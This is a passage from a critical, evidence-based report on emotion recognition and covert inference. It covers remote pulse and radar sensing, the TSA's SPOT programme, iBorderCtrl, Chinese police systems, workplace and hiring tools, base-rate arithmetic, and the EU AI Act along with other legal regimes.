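| Heart, pulse, sweat, breathing and skin temperature | 52% | 33% |
| Brain activity | 69% | 42% |
| Face | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| All of them | 77.5% | 49.4% |

The full combination was more accurate than the face alone by 2.5 percentage points with three categories and 1.7 points with seven. That is about 16 and 11 more clips classified correctly out of 634. Both gains are smaller than their reported standard deviations, which range from about three to six points, so they may not be real improvements.

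The researchers did not test the face combined with only heart, sweat, breathing and temperature signals, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the brain recordings. On their own, those body signals were less accurate in the three-category test than always answering "negative", which would be right 69% of the time. In the seven-category test, however, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 26% for always answering "disgust".

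Even the contribution of the brain recordings is uncertain, because electrodes on the scalp also pick up electrical activity from facial muscles. The researchers filtered the recordings to remove noise, but if some muscle activity remained, the program analyzing them could have been detecting the same facial movements as the camera.

The voting may also have given the combination an unfair advantage. Each program's votes were weighted by how well it recognised each emotion in tests. If those tests used the same clips as the final evaluation, the weights were set using the answers to that evaluation.

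According to *MMME*, adding skin conductance to video in CAS(ME)3 did not improve recognition as much as hoped, although adding depth images did help. *MMME* suggests that poor noise removal may be the reason. Timing could be another, because bodily responses to an emotion can take between 3 and 15 seconds to appear or run their course, much longer than a micro-expression lasts. A rise in sweating might be linked to the brief frown, to an ordinary expression a few seconds earlier, or to the film in general.

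To test how much body signals add, researchers could run the same program twice, first with each person's own signals and then with signals from someone else who was watching a different film. If accuracy hardly fell, the body signals had contributed little.

### Measuring the body from a distance

All the body signals in *MMME* came from sensors attached to the participants, who could hardly have failed to notice a cap with 64 electrodes. Covert use requires a sensor that works from a distance. The most familiar method is remote photoplethysmography, which estimates the pulse from ordinary video:

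1. Software finds the face and selects areas of bare skin, such as the forehead and cheeks.
2. It averages the colour of all the pixels in each area, frame by frame. A single pixel is too noisy, but the average of thousands can reveal a change too faint for anyone to see.
3. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the skin. Blood absorbs green light strongly, so the skin reflects slightly less of it for a moment.
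4. The software removes changes that are too slow or too fast to be a pulse, typically keeping those between 0.7 and 4 cycles a second, or 42 to 240 beats a minute.
5. It finds the strongest remaining rhythm. If the colour rises and falls 1.2 times a second, the estimated pulse is 72 beats a minute.

When a person sits still in good light, this method can measure heart rate to within a few beats a minute of a contact sensor. That is enough to tell a resting pulse from a racing one, but not to detect the 0.7-beat change in *MMME*. In a five-second video, the basic calculation in the last step can only distinguish rates at least 12 beats apart. A 30-second video narrows this to two beats, but a brief reaction is over by then.

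Software can estimate values between those steps or time the individual beats. But the average interval between heartbeats in *MMME* shortened by only 10 milliseconds, which is less than the 33 milliseconds between frames on a camera running at 30 frames a second. Averaging over several beats helps if the recording is very clean.

Measuring a traveller's pulse from video of her face would often be difficult at a border. When she turns her head, the light on her cheek changes far more than it does with a heartbeat. Talking and nodding can also create rhythms that look like a pulse. Indoor lighting may flicker, and a screen in front of her can change the colour of her face. To avoid such problems, *MMME* lit each participant with three 600-watt lamps running on direct current.

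Skin tone also affects how well a camera can measure the pulse. Melanin absorbs light, so darker skin reflects less of it back to the camera and the pulse is harder to separate from noise. A system could therefore make more mistakes about darker-skinned travellers even if its emotion labels were unbiased, and testing only on lighter skin would hide the problem. In *egoEMOTION*, which used optical pulse sensors on the nose and ear, five participants had the second-darkest of the six skin types on a standard scale and none had the darkest.

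Facial movement can also distort heart rate estimates made from video. *MMME* describes an earlier study by Gupta and colleagues, which estimated heart rate from facial video and found that it fluctuated more during micro-expressions. But a moving brow changes how the skin reflects light, so some of the apparent fluctuation could come from the movement rather than the heart.

Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation from skin, so they work in the dark and depend less on skin colour. They can follow breathing because the area around the nostrils cools when a person inhales and warms when they exhale. They can also detect the nose cooling as its blood vessels narrow, but cold weather cools the nose too, and a mask can hide it.

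Radar measures movement of the chest. The device sends out radio waves and compares them with the waves that bounce back. If the chest moves a distance d towards it, the returning wave shifts by:

phase shift = 4π × d ÷ wavelength

A 60-gigahertz radio wave has a wavelength of 5 millimetres. A heartbeat that moves the chest by a quarter of a millimetre shifts the reflected wave by about 36 degrees, or a tenth of a cycle. Breathing can move the chest by 5 millimetres, which shifts the wave by two cycles. The software therefore has to find a small, fast movement on top of a large, slow one. If the traveller steps forward by a few centimetres, that movement may hide both.

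Radio waves pass through clothing, which gives radar an advantage for covert use. Someone who notices a camera can turn away or cover her face, but she may not know that a radar unit behind a wall panel is measuring her breathing.

None of these methods can measure everything a laboratory can. Jammot and colleagues note that heart rate can be estimated from facial video, but skin conductance remains difficult to measure this way. Brain recordings still need electrodes or other specialised equipment close to the head. The signals that work best from a distance are therefore mostly heart rate and breathing, but the most impressive results for identifying emotions used other signals.

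### From a correct pulse to a feeling

Even if the camera at the border measured the traveller's pulse perfectly, the officer would still need to know her normal pulse. Siegel and colleagues found that fear raised heart rate by about half a standard deviation above the same person's resting level, but the officer has never measured the traveller at rest.

If half the travellers were afraid and their pulses were on average half a standard deviation higher than the others', the best single cut-off would sort about 60% of travellers correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even that assumes the others are calm, when some will have hurried to the desk, drunk coffee or caught a fever.

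Someone who can watch the same person for months can learn more from body signals. An employer with access to a worker's laptop camera could learn her usual pulse at different times of day and notice when it rises in meetings with a particular manager. The employer could then learn which subjects to raise when it wanted to put her under pressure, even though it wouldn't know whether she was afraid, angry or excited.

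An accurate pulse reading can also reveal things unrelated to emotion. If the recording is good enough to time individual beats, it may show an irregular heart rhythm that the traveller has not disclosed or does not know she has. The system could detect this correctly even if it misjudged whether she was afraid.

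## What happened when police, borders and employers used such systems

The United States has spent years trying to find dangerous travellers by having officers, rather than cameras, look for hidden fear. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, began testing the method in 2003 and introduced it nationally in fiscal year 2007 as Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012, about 3,000 officers were watching passengers at 176 airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT in *Aviation Security* (2013).

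These officers had no software or sensors, so we can't use SPOT to judge how accurate a camera would be. But the programme relied on the same idea, that people planning harm feel stress or fear and show visible signs of it. According to *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, an opinion article in The Skeptic, the programme drew on Ekman's work and its 94 criteria included micro-expressions.

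### How SPOT worked

Officers worked in pairs, watching the security queue and chatting briefly with passengers. The TSA said officers needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. They gave points for behaviours on a list, and a passenger with enough points went through a pat-down, a bag search and more conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the passenger gained more points or if they found something such as a forged document.

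The TSA kept its list of suspicious behaviors secret until someone leaked it in 2015. According to *Bad Trip* (2017), a critical report by the American Civil Liberties Union, the list included yawning, whistling, arriving late, making little eye contact, staring with wide eyes, and giving vague or overly specific answers.

The ACLU sued for the TSA's records and obtained more than 13,000 pages. They show that some officers had worked in plain clothes since at least 2009, and that the TSA trained officers to use "casual conversation" to look for deception. Many travellers would not have known that anyone was assessing their feelings, so the inference was covert even though it involved no technology. Refusing to talk didn't always help, and in Minneapolis an officer sent a traveller for extra screening because he "appeared to be deliberately evading my questions".

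### What the officers found

GAO analysed two years of records from 49 airports. Officers had pulled aside about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or one in every 167 passengers pulled aside. At 13 minutes each, the searches and questioning took about 13,000 hours of passengers' time.

Skift, a travel news site, reports that SPOT referrals led to 1,083 arrests in the programme's first four and a half years, none of them on terrorism charges. The reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, false documents and undeclared currency. TSA officials told GAO that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but that the TSA rarely learned the outcome.

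The lack of terrorism charges doesn't prove that officers missed any terrorists, since there may have been none to find, but the arrests don't show that officers could recognise one either. A passenger with an outstanding warrant may have looked nervous because of it, or the police may have found the warrant in a records check after the passenger was stopped for something unrelated, such as yawning. GAO cites a 2008 study in which JASON, a scientific advisory group, warned against treating success at finding drug smugglers as success at finding terrorists.

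To test whether the TSA's SPOT program worked, the Department of Homeland Security paid a contractor to compare 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT with 71,589 chosen at random at 43 airports. The contractor reported in 2011 that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of "high-risk". A passenger could count as high-risk, for example, for having a forged document or a serious prohibited item, or for being arrested by the police.

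This would be impressive if officers had treated the two groups alike, but GAO found several reasons to doubt it:

- Officers knew which passengers were the random ones, and may have searched them less carefully.
- The SPOT passengers already had enough points to be pulled aside, while most of the random ones started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT passengers were more likely to meet a police officer and therefore to face arrest.
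- Officers screened 61% of the random passengers between July and September 2010, but only 33% of the SPOT passengers. The mix of travellers changes with the season.
- At one airport, officers "randomly" chose passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind.

The contractor also tested 41 of the signs and found that 14 were more common among passengers who were high-risk by at least one definition. GAO repeated the analysis, extended it to the full set of records, and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. Homeland Security replied that GAO had introduced errors by using different statistical methods. GAO answered that it had first repeated the contractor's own method. Neither count is reliable, because the database let officers record only eight behaviours per passenger and had few checks for errors.

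Officers also applied the list very differently. Over two years, their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers took no part in any referral. The airport where they worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO measured, so some of it may reflect differences in passengers. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently.

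A vague list leaves room for prejudice. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questions than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes, and the researchers concluded that the first result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour. In the United States, some SPOT officers complained of racial profiling, and the ACLU says that internal TSA investigations support the allegations at several airports.

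### The end of the programme

SPOT had cost about $900 million by 2012, and the ACLU puts the total at $1.5 billion or more by 2015. In 2013, GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence for the behavioral signs. The TSA reduced funding and cut the list to 36 signs, then cited 178 sources to support them.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) examined all 178 sources the TSA had cited as support for its 36 behavioural signs. More than three quarters were things like news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three contained valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support, which left 28 signs without any. Some of the 28 may still be useful, since they may not have been properly studied, but the TSA had been searching people based on them for years. In a separate review that year, GAO noted that the TSA had data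 on how well its baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection.

The TSA ended the stand-alone programme and abolished the officers' post in early fiscal year 2018. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that screeners trained in the method still used it, mostly when working alongside dogs.

### The iBorderCtrl interview

GAO's 2013 audit cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that people could not code micro-expressions frame by frame fast enough for use at a checkpoint, but that software might one day combine facial movements with other signs. From 2016 to 2019, the European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that tried something similar.

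Travellers would register online before their trip and answer an animated border guard's questions, such as what was in their suitcase. Software would analyse small movements of the face and head through the webcam and calculate a risk of deception. A human guard at the border would see the result and make the decision. The project planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

There was little evidence that the lie detector worked. James O'Shea, Keeley Crockett and colleagues describe an early test in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (2018). About 30 volunteers acted out packing a suitcase, then either lied or told the truth when the animated guard questioned them. The software classified about three quarters of the test material correctly. If it had classified the same share of 30 people correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about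 57% to 87%.

The volunteers were also acting, and faced no risk of being refused entry. A real smuggler has more to fear than an actor, which could make lies easier to detect, but honest travellers may be afraid too. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border and answered honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as false. One person's experience can't establish an error rate, but a small test with actors could easily underestimate how often such mistakes happen.

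Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, asked the European agency funding the project for documents about it, including ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld many of them, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests, and Breyer sued. The EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour in 2021, and the Court of Justice rejected his appeal for wider access in 2023. Neither court ruled on whether the lie detector worked or whether border agencies could lawfully use it.

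### How well AI detects lies

Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie Detection Algorithms Disrupt the Social Dynamics of Accusation Behavior*, trained a program on short written statements about people's weekend plans, half of them false. It classified about two thirds correctly, while human judges did no better than chance. The Skeptic's headline claim that AI is no better than people at spotting liars is therefore too broad. But the program analyzed only text, not anyone's face or pulse.

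In the same experiment, people seldom accused anyone of lying when they judged without the program. When it was available, only a minority asked for its prediction, but those who did usually followed it when it indicated a lie. A border officer who would otherwise hesitate to accuse a traveller might do so if a program flagged a lie, even if the program was wrong a third of the time.

In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Timothy Levine asked a general-purpose AI model to judge whether people in video and audio recordings were lying. In one comparison from the 12 experiments, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, because it judged most people to be lying. A company could advertise that such a model "detects 86% of lies", even though its overall accuracy on equal numbers of lies and truths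 would be about 53%, nearly the same as the 54% that GAO gives as the human average.

The model's answers also depended on the setting, and in some other conditions it tended to judge people truthful. Newer models are much more capable and may do better, but they may still find little if recordings contain only weak signs of lying. The facial studies by Shen and colleagues and in *Lie to my face* leave the same doubt.

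### Chinese police and prisons

Chinese companies have gone further in selling emotion recognition to the police. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, describes the market around 2020. Police wanted the software for interrogations and investigations. Some companies trained officers to use it, and some forces shared data to help improve it. The Star's *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns* (2021) mentions cameras for monitoring a suspect's face during questioning.

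According to ARTICLE 19, some companies also hinted that their products could get around the legal protection against self-incrimination. Police could use a confident reading against a suspect who stayed silent, even if the reading were false.

It is harder to establish how widely the police used these products. TechNode (2019), citing the Financial Times, describes emotion recognition as a way to identify criminal suspects quickly from video, which is a claim about what the technology could do. Taipei Times (2021) gives firmer evidence of use, reporting that the company Taigusys had installed its systems in prisons, police checkpoints, schools and care homes. A company representative said the technology could have prevented an attack in Guangxi, where a security guard stabbed 41 people. Nobody can check this claim, because nobody knows what the system would have displayed before the attack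 or how many peaceful guards it would have flagged.

Business Chief's *Chinese Firm Taigusys Launches Emotion-Recognition System* reports that Huawei, China Mobile and PetroChina were among Taigusys's 36 clients, but that none had disclosed whether it had bought the emotion software. The client list is therefore weak evidence that these companies used it.

Some people had no realistic chance to refuse these systems. *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*, a BBC News report by Wakefield, describes how a Chinese company tried its software on Uyghurs, a minority that the state already watches closely. "Tested" here means that the company ran the software on people, not that it measured how often the software was right about their feelings.

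ARTICLE 19 found little sign in 2021 that the companies it studied planned to export their products. By June 2026, Chinese firms were showing similar technology to foreign police. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a police equipment exhibition in Beijing where some firms claimed to measure suspects' "core motivation". Indonesia expressed interest in Chinese police equipment, particularly for counterterrorism, though Zhang doesn't report that it ordered any of these devices.

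Tiandy, a surveillance company from Tianjin, demonstrated a camera that it said could measure the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow of up to six people at once. They had to stand in front of it for about ten seconds. A screen showed each person's readings beside a live image and highlighted abnormal readings in yellow or red. Tiandy recommended the camera for the area where suspects wait for interrogation. Four cameras could cover two dozen people there.

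The company said the readings were more than 90% accurate, but Zhang reports no independent test, and the figure is hard to interpret. If it means that nine readings in ten are right, about ten would be wrong in a set of four readings for each of 24 detainees. If it means that a typical reading is within 10% of the true value, someone with a blood pressure of 130 could get a reading anywhere from 117 to 143. A fair test would compare the camera with a medical cuff and a contact pulse sensor on people who were moving, talking and frightened.

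Even accurate readings would reveal little about guilt, because almost anyone waiting for a police interrogation has reason to be tense. An interrogator could still use the readings, for example by starting with the detainee who seemed most frightened.

Tiandy also described more defensible uses. It said the system could warn staff that a detainee was having a medical crisis, and could report officers who left a detainee unattended or carried out an interrogation alone. For the medical use, a custody nurse needs an accurate blood pressure reading but no inference about the detainee's emotions. If the police used the camera only for medical monitoring, the nurse could see the readings and the interrogator would not need to.

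### Hiring

Employers have also bought software that analyses faces, though often to judge personality rather than hidden feelings. Scientific American reports that Airtame, a company with about 100 employees, started using interview software from the German firm Retorio after its hiring manager looked for a better hiring method in 2018. Applicants recorded 60-second answers to two or three questions. The software analysed their faces, voices and words, scored them on five personality traits, and gave recruiters a ranked list of applicants.

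The manager, Mark Gray, believed that the software worked because several recent hires in sales had performed in line with their scores. This is weak evidence because it covers a few people in one department, and Airtame couldn't see how rejected applicants would have performed. If managers knew the scores, they might also have expected more from high scorers and rated them more generously.

Retorio's software learned from videos that paid volunteers had labelled with personality traits. It could therefore learn which applicants look conscientious to strangers, but those applicants may not actually be conscientious. A better test would be to score a large group of applicants, hire without anyone seeing the scores, and compare the scores with the hired applicants' performance a year later.

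Applicants also adapt to these systems. AI interviews became so common in South Korea that job coaches made their clients practise for them. Applicants who can pay for a coach may learn to behave in ways the software scores highly, so their scores may partly reflect coaching.

HireVue, another interview company, analysed applicants' words and tone of voice and hired an outside auditor to look for bias. Such an audit is useful, but software can treat every group equally and still predict job performance poorly.

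### Monitoring at work

Reports about emotion monitoring in offices often confuse patents with products. In July 2026, several outlets covered a Meta patent for a wearable device. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) explains that the device would record and transcribe what a person says and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Toohey (2026), in *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*, adds that it would interpret sighs and laughter. Like the other companies' patents, this one suggests interest in the technology but does not show that it is in use.

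Burger King announced in 2026 that it was introducing an AI chatbot called Patty in workers' headsets, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Patty tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", and alerts staff when a drinks machine is running low. Workers may find this intrusive, but the software checks words that customers can also hear, so a cashier who said "thank you" while hiding irritation would still pass.

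In *'Every smile you fake'*, an article for Insider, Teh reports that the developers of a Chinese office system claim it can even detect when an employee is faking a smile. Such a system would directly expose masking, but this is only their claim, and the software that Varanka and colleagues tested did very badly at detecting the cheek movement of a genuine smile.

Employers can also look for feelings in text. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) states that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells employee surveys, told the magazine that secrecy turns listening into monitoring. Secrecy makes monitoring worse, but employees who know about the software may stop complaining in chat, and their employer would then lose a source of honest information.

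### Rare threats and common feelings

A system with the same accuracy can be nearly useless at an airport and fairly informative in an office. Two numbers describe the accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of the people with some property, such as hostile intent, whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. Together with the base rate, they determine how many flags are right:

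share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which is better than any system above has demonstrated in real use. The table shows the expected results for a million travellers, ten of them hostile, and for a thousand employees, 200 of them hiding distress.

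| | Airport | Office |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the property | 10 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 8 | 160 |
| Missed | 2 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 100,000 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1 in 12,500 | 2 in 3 |

The system flags 80% of the people with the property it looks for and 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight in both the workplace and the airport. A flagged employee is probably distressed, because the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1. For a traveller, the odds rise from 1:99,999 to only about 1:12,500. For half the airport flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent traveller in 125,000.

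Supporters of screening can reasonably reply that officers wouldn't arrest everyone the system flagged. They would look more closely at 100,000 people instead of a million, and eight of the ten hostile travellers would be among them. If the next check were a bag search that reliably found weapons, the system would save a lot of work. But at SPOT's 13 minutes each, the flagged travellers would together lose about 21,700 hours, or 2,700 for each hostile traveller in the group.

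The reply also works only if the second check is independent of the first. An officer who questions a flagged traveller and looks for signs of fear may repeat the machine's mistake, because a traveller who was nervous in front of the camera will probably be nervous with the officer too. A weapons search avoids this problem, but it finds only people who are carrying weapons.

SPOT's success rate looks better than one in 12,500 because an arrest for any offence counted as a success. Outstanding warrants, drug offences and immigration offences are far more common than terrorism. An agency can raise its success rate by broadening its target, without getting any better at finding the people it originally sought.

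The base-rate objection is therefore strong for rare threats but weak for common feelings, provided that the software is accurate. Nobody has shown that it can detect hidden distress at work with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, it would correctly flag 120 employees and wrongly flag 240, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

If the better figures were achievable, the main objection in the office would be about exposure rather than error, since the employer would have identified 160 people who had chosen to hide their distress. It might only want to know how common distress is, and for that it wouldn't need to identify anyone. The system flags 24% of the staff, and a short calculation corrects for its mistakes:

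(24% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 20%

The calculation gives the true share only if the employer already knows the system's error rates among its own staff. To find them, it would have to ask a sample of employees how they feel. It could instead ask everyone in an anonymous questionnaire, which needs no camera and lets each employee decide what to reveal.

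## Legal limits and technical defences

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies however accurate the system is, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It doesn't cover shops, borders or police stations, where the same software remains legal under certain conditions.

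### The ban at work and in education

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives two of their examples of banned uses: a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, and a school that uses AI to infer whether students are interested. The call centre may still track its customers' emotions by voice, according to Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), but Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* adds that companies need safeguards to stop such software from detecting the workers' emotions too.

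The guidelines interpret both exceptions narrowly. A safety reason has to concern life or health, so a shop can't use the software to catch staff who steal. A medical reason doesn't include general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression, which rules out the "employee wellness programs" that Waseda University suggested. The hospital that monitored Marie, the surgeon, could argue that it was protecting patients' lives, but it would presumably have to show that distressed surgeons are dangerous.

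The ban also has no exception for consent. An employee cannot authorise her employer's software to track her mood, even if she wants it to. This avoids the problem of workers agreeing out of fear, but it also overrides workers who sincerely consent.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, let humans oversee the results and test accuracy, though the Act sets no minimum for it. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using a high-risk system.

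These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The amendments left the workplace ban and the duty to notify people unchanged.

| Date | What starts to apply to emotion recognition |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban at work and in education |
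| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that a system is operating |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk duties won't apply to older systems unless their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before December 2027, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the duties. A border agency could use such a model until August 2030 before the duties took effect.

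For now, notice is the main duty the Act imposes outside work and education. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty covers both live and recorded analysis, and that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* lists written notices, icons and spoken announcements as ways to comply. Nobody has to explain why the system is operating. A clear sign about emotion recognition at the border desk could be enough, even if it didn't mention that the officer was looking for fear.

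### The definitions that decide cases

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Three parts of this definition determine whether a product falls under the rules.

Data-protection law defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification, but the AI Act's definition omits that requirement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) therefore include heartbeats, brain recordings and typing rhythm, whether or not they identify anyone. A court might disagree, because *Recital 14*, an explanatory note in the Act, requires readers to interpret the term in light of data-protection law. Under that narrower reading, the rules might not apply at all to software that doesn't identify anyone.

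Typed words are not biometric data under the draft, so an employer may infer anger from what someone writes in workplace chat, but not from how hard she types. The workplace ban itself doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission infers that limit from the rest of the Act, and according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, a Commission official acknowledged that the 2025 guidelines are not legally binding.

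The rules also distinguish emotions from physical states. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* lists happiness, anger, shame and contempt among the emotions, and excludes pain and fatigue. A camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep is therefore outside the rules, though it may measure the same eyelid and head movements as a camera that looks for sadness. Stress is on neither list. The Commission's draft tries to stop companies from escaping the rules by relabelling emotions, for example by calling anger an "angry attitude".

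Finally, there has to be an inference. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* distinguishes detecting a smile, which is not emotion recognition, from concluding that the person is happy, which is. Barrett and colleagues call this step from display to feeling a reverse inference. According to the European Commission, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile because nobody uses the count to judge how they feel.

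### A camera that reports only pulse

Suppose a camera estimates a detainee's heart rate and displays the number to a custody nurse. The draft guidelines treat heartbeats as biometric data, but the emotion rules don't apply because the camera's purpose is medical and it infers no emotion. The simplest pulse software might not count as AI.

The answer changes if the seller advertises the camera as a way to find nervous suspects, because the Act's rules depend on a product's intended purpose, including what its advertising promises. Tiandy recommended its camera for the area where suspects wait for interrogation, and a seller who did that would struggle to claim that it intended only medical uses.

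However, the definition leaves a gap. If software displays only a pulse of 118 and an interrogator decides that the detainee is afraid, the emotion rules probably don't apply, because a person drew the inference. The detainee is no better off than if the software had displayed the word "fear", and may be worse off if the interrogator knows less than the software's designers about why pulses rise.

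### A micro-expression tool in a job interview

The Commission's 2025 guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so a tool that watches applicants and reports "fear" is illegal throughout the EU.

A seller might instead report only that an applicant's inner eyebrows rose for a third of a second and let the recruiter interpret it. This defence is weak because the Act exempts the bare detection of "readily apparent" expressions, and a movement that most people can't see hardly qualifies. The seller would also find it hard to explain why a recruiter wanted the information except to judge feelings.

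Personality scores are more likely to get round the ban. Retorio's software scored applicants on five personality traits, which are not emotions and not clearly intentions. Labelling an applicant "anxious" could therefore be illegal while giving them a high score for "neuroticism" was allowed, even if the software inferred both from the same facial movement. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk under a separate heading, but the duties for high-risk software also don't begin until December 2027.

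### A police interrogation room

The ban protects people at work but doesn't cover a suspect under questioning, so police may use software to infer a suspect's feelings if other laws allow it. The Act classes "polygraphs and similar tools" used in police and immigration work as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", which would also be high-risk but not banned.

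Police also don't always have to tell suspects that they are using such a system. The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. The exemption doesn't authorise police to use these systems, so they would need legal authority from elsewhere. But if national law provides that authority, the AI Act currently requires neither notice nor the high-risk safeguards.

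National rules of evidence provide some protection. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998 that polygraph results were completely unsuitable as evidence, and micro-expression scores would probably fare no better. But such rules don't necessarily stop an interrogator from using a reading of a suspect's emotions to choose the next question. The reading may lead to a confession without ever being mentioned in court.

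BusinessWorld reports that one ban does apply to police, who may not use biometric data alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. That could rule out a screening system that labelled a traveller "hostile" from her face and pulse, but probably not one that labelled her "afraid" and left an officer to decide what to do next.

A border agency also has a weaker case than detectives for not giving notice. If it uses the software to decide whom to admit, it isn't obviously investigating crime and should tell travellers, though the exemption may apply if it says it is looking for smugglers.

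### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to certain sensitive data, including health data, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone, but it does not list emotions. A video of the traveller's eyebrows may therefore get only ordinary protection. Her pulse may get extra protection as health data, even though it reveals less about which emotion she feels.

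In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive information from them, such as a person's sexual orientation from the name of a partner. According to a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, software could infer people's opinions from their facial reactions at a political event, and a record of someone's expressions over time could reveal depression.

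A company needs a legal basis for using even ordinary personal data and has to tell people what it is doing with them. In 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls without properly informing them. The bank's purpose was fairly mild, as it wanted to know which dissatisfied customers to ring back. The fine shows that regulators could act against covert inference before the AI Act existed.

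The GDPR also lets people ask for corrections to inaccurate data about them, but a record of hidden fear is much harder to disprove than a wrong address.

### The United States, Britain, China and South Korea

The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition. The nearest law is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stops most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or applicants but exempts government employers. The Act defines lie detectors to include polygraphs and similar devices used to judge honesty, so it could cover a micro-expression tool sold as a lie detector, though it wouldn't cover the same tool sold as a measure of enthusiasm.

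A job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under Massachusetts's own lie-detector law, alleging that software had analysed his expressions and voice in a HireVue video interview to judge his honesty. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, finding the claim plausible but not deciding whether the software was a lie detector.

Illinois has stricter rules than most states. Private companies there need written consent before they collect scans of face geometry, and employers that use AI to analyse video interviews must explain the analysis to applicants and get their consent. The face-scan law doesn't apply to state agencies or the police. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1221, proposed restricting emotion recognition in workplace surveillance tools.

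Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. A British employer therefore has to justify emotion recognition under general data-protection law, which is difficult but possible. In 2022 the data-protection regulator warned organisations against "immature" emotion analysis and said it had not yet seen any that met the legal requirements. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, including ones that infer emotions.

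China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric data as sensitive. Companies generally need separate consent and a specific, necessary purpose, and cameras in public places must serve public security and have conspicuous signs. As written, these rules would restrict many commercial uses. But state bodies don't have to notify people if doing so would interfere with their duties, so the law offers little protection in the prisons and police checkpoints where Taigusys installed its systems.

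South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, doesn't ban emotion recognition. It classes some AI used in hiring and some biometric analysis used in criminal investigations as "high-impact", and companies must tell users in advance about high-impact AI. The "user" may be the employer that bought the interview software rather than the applicant, in which case the company could comply without telling the applicant.

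### Where covert inference remains lawful

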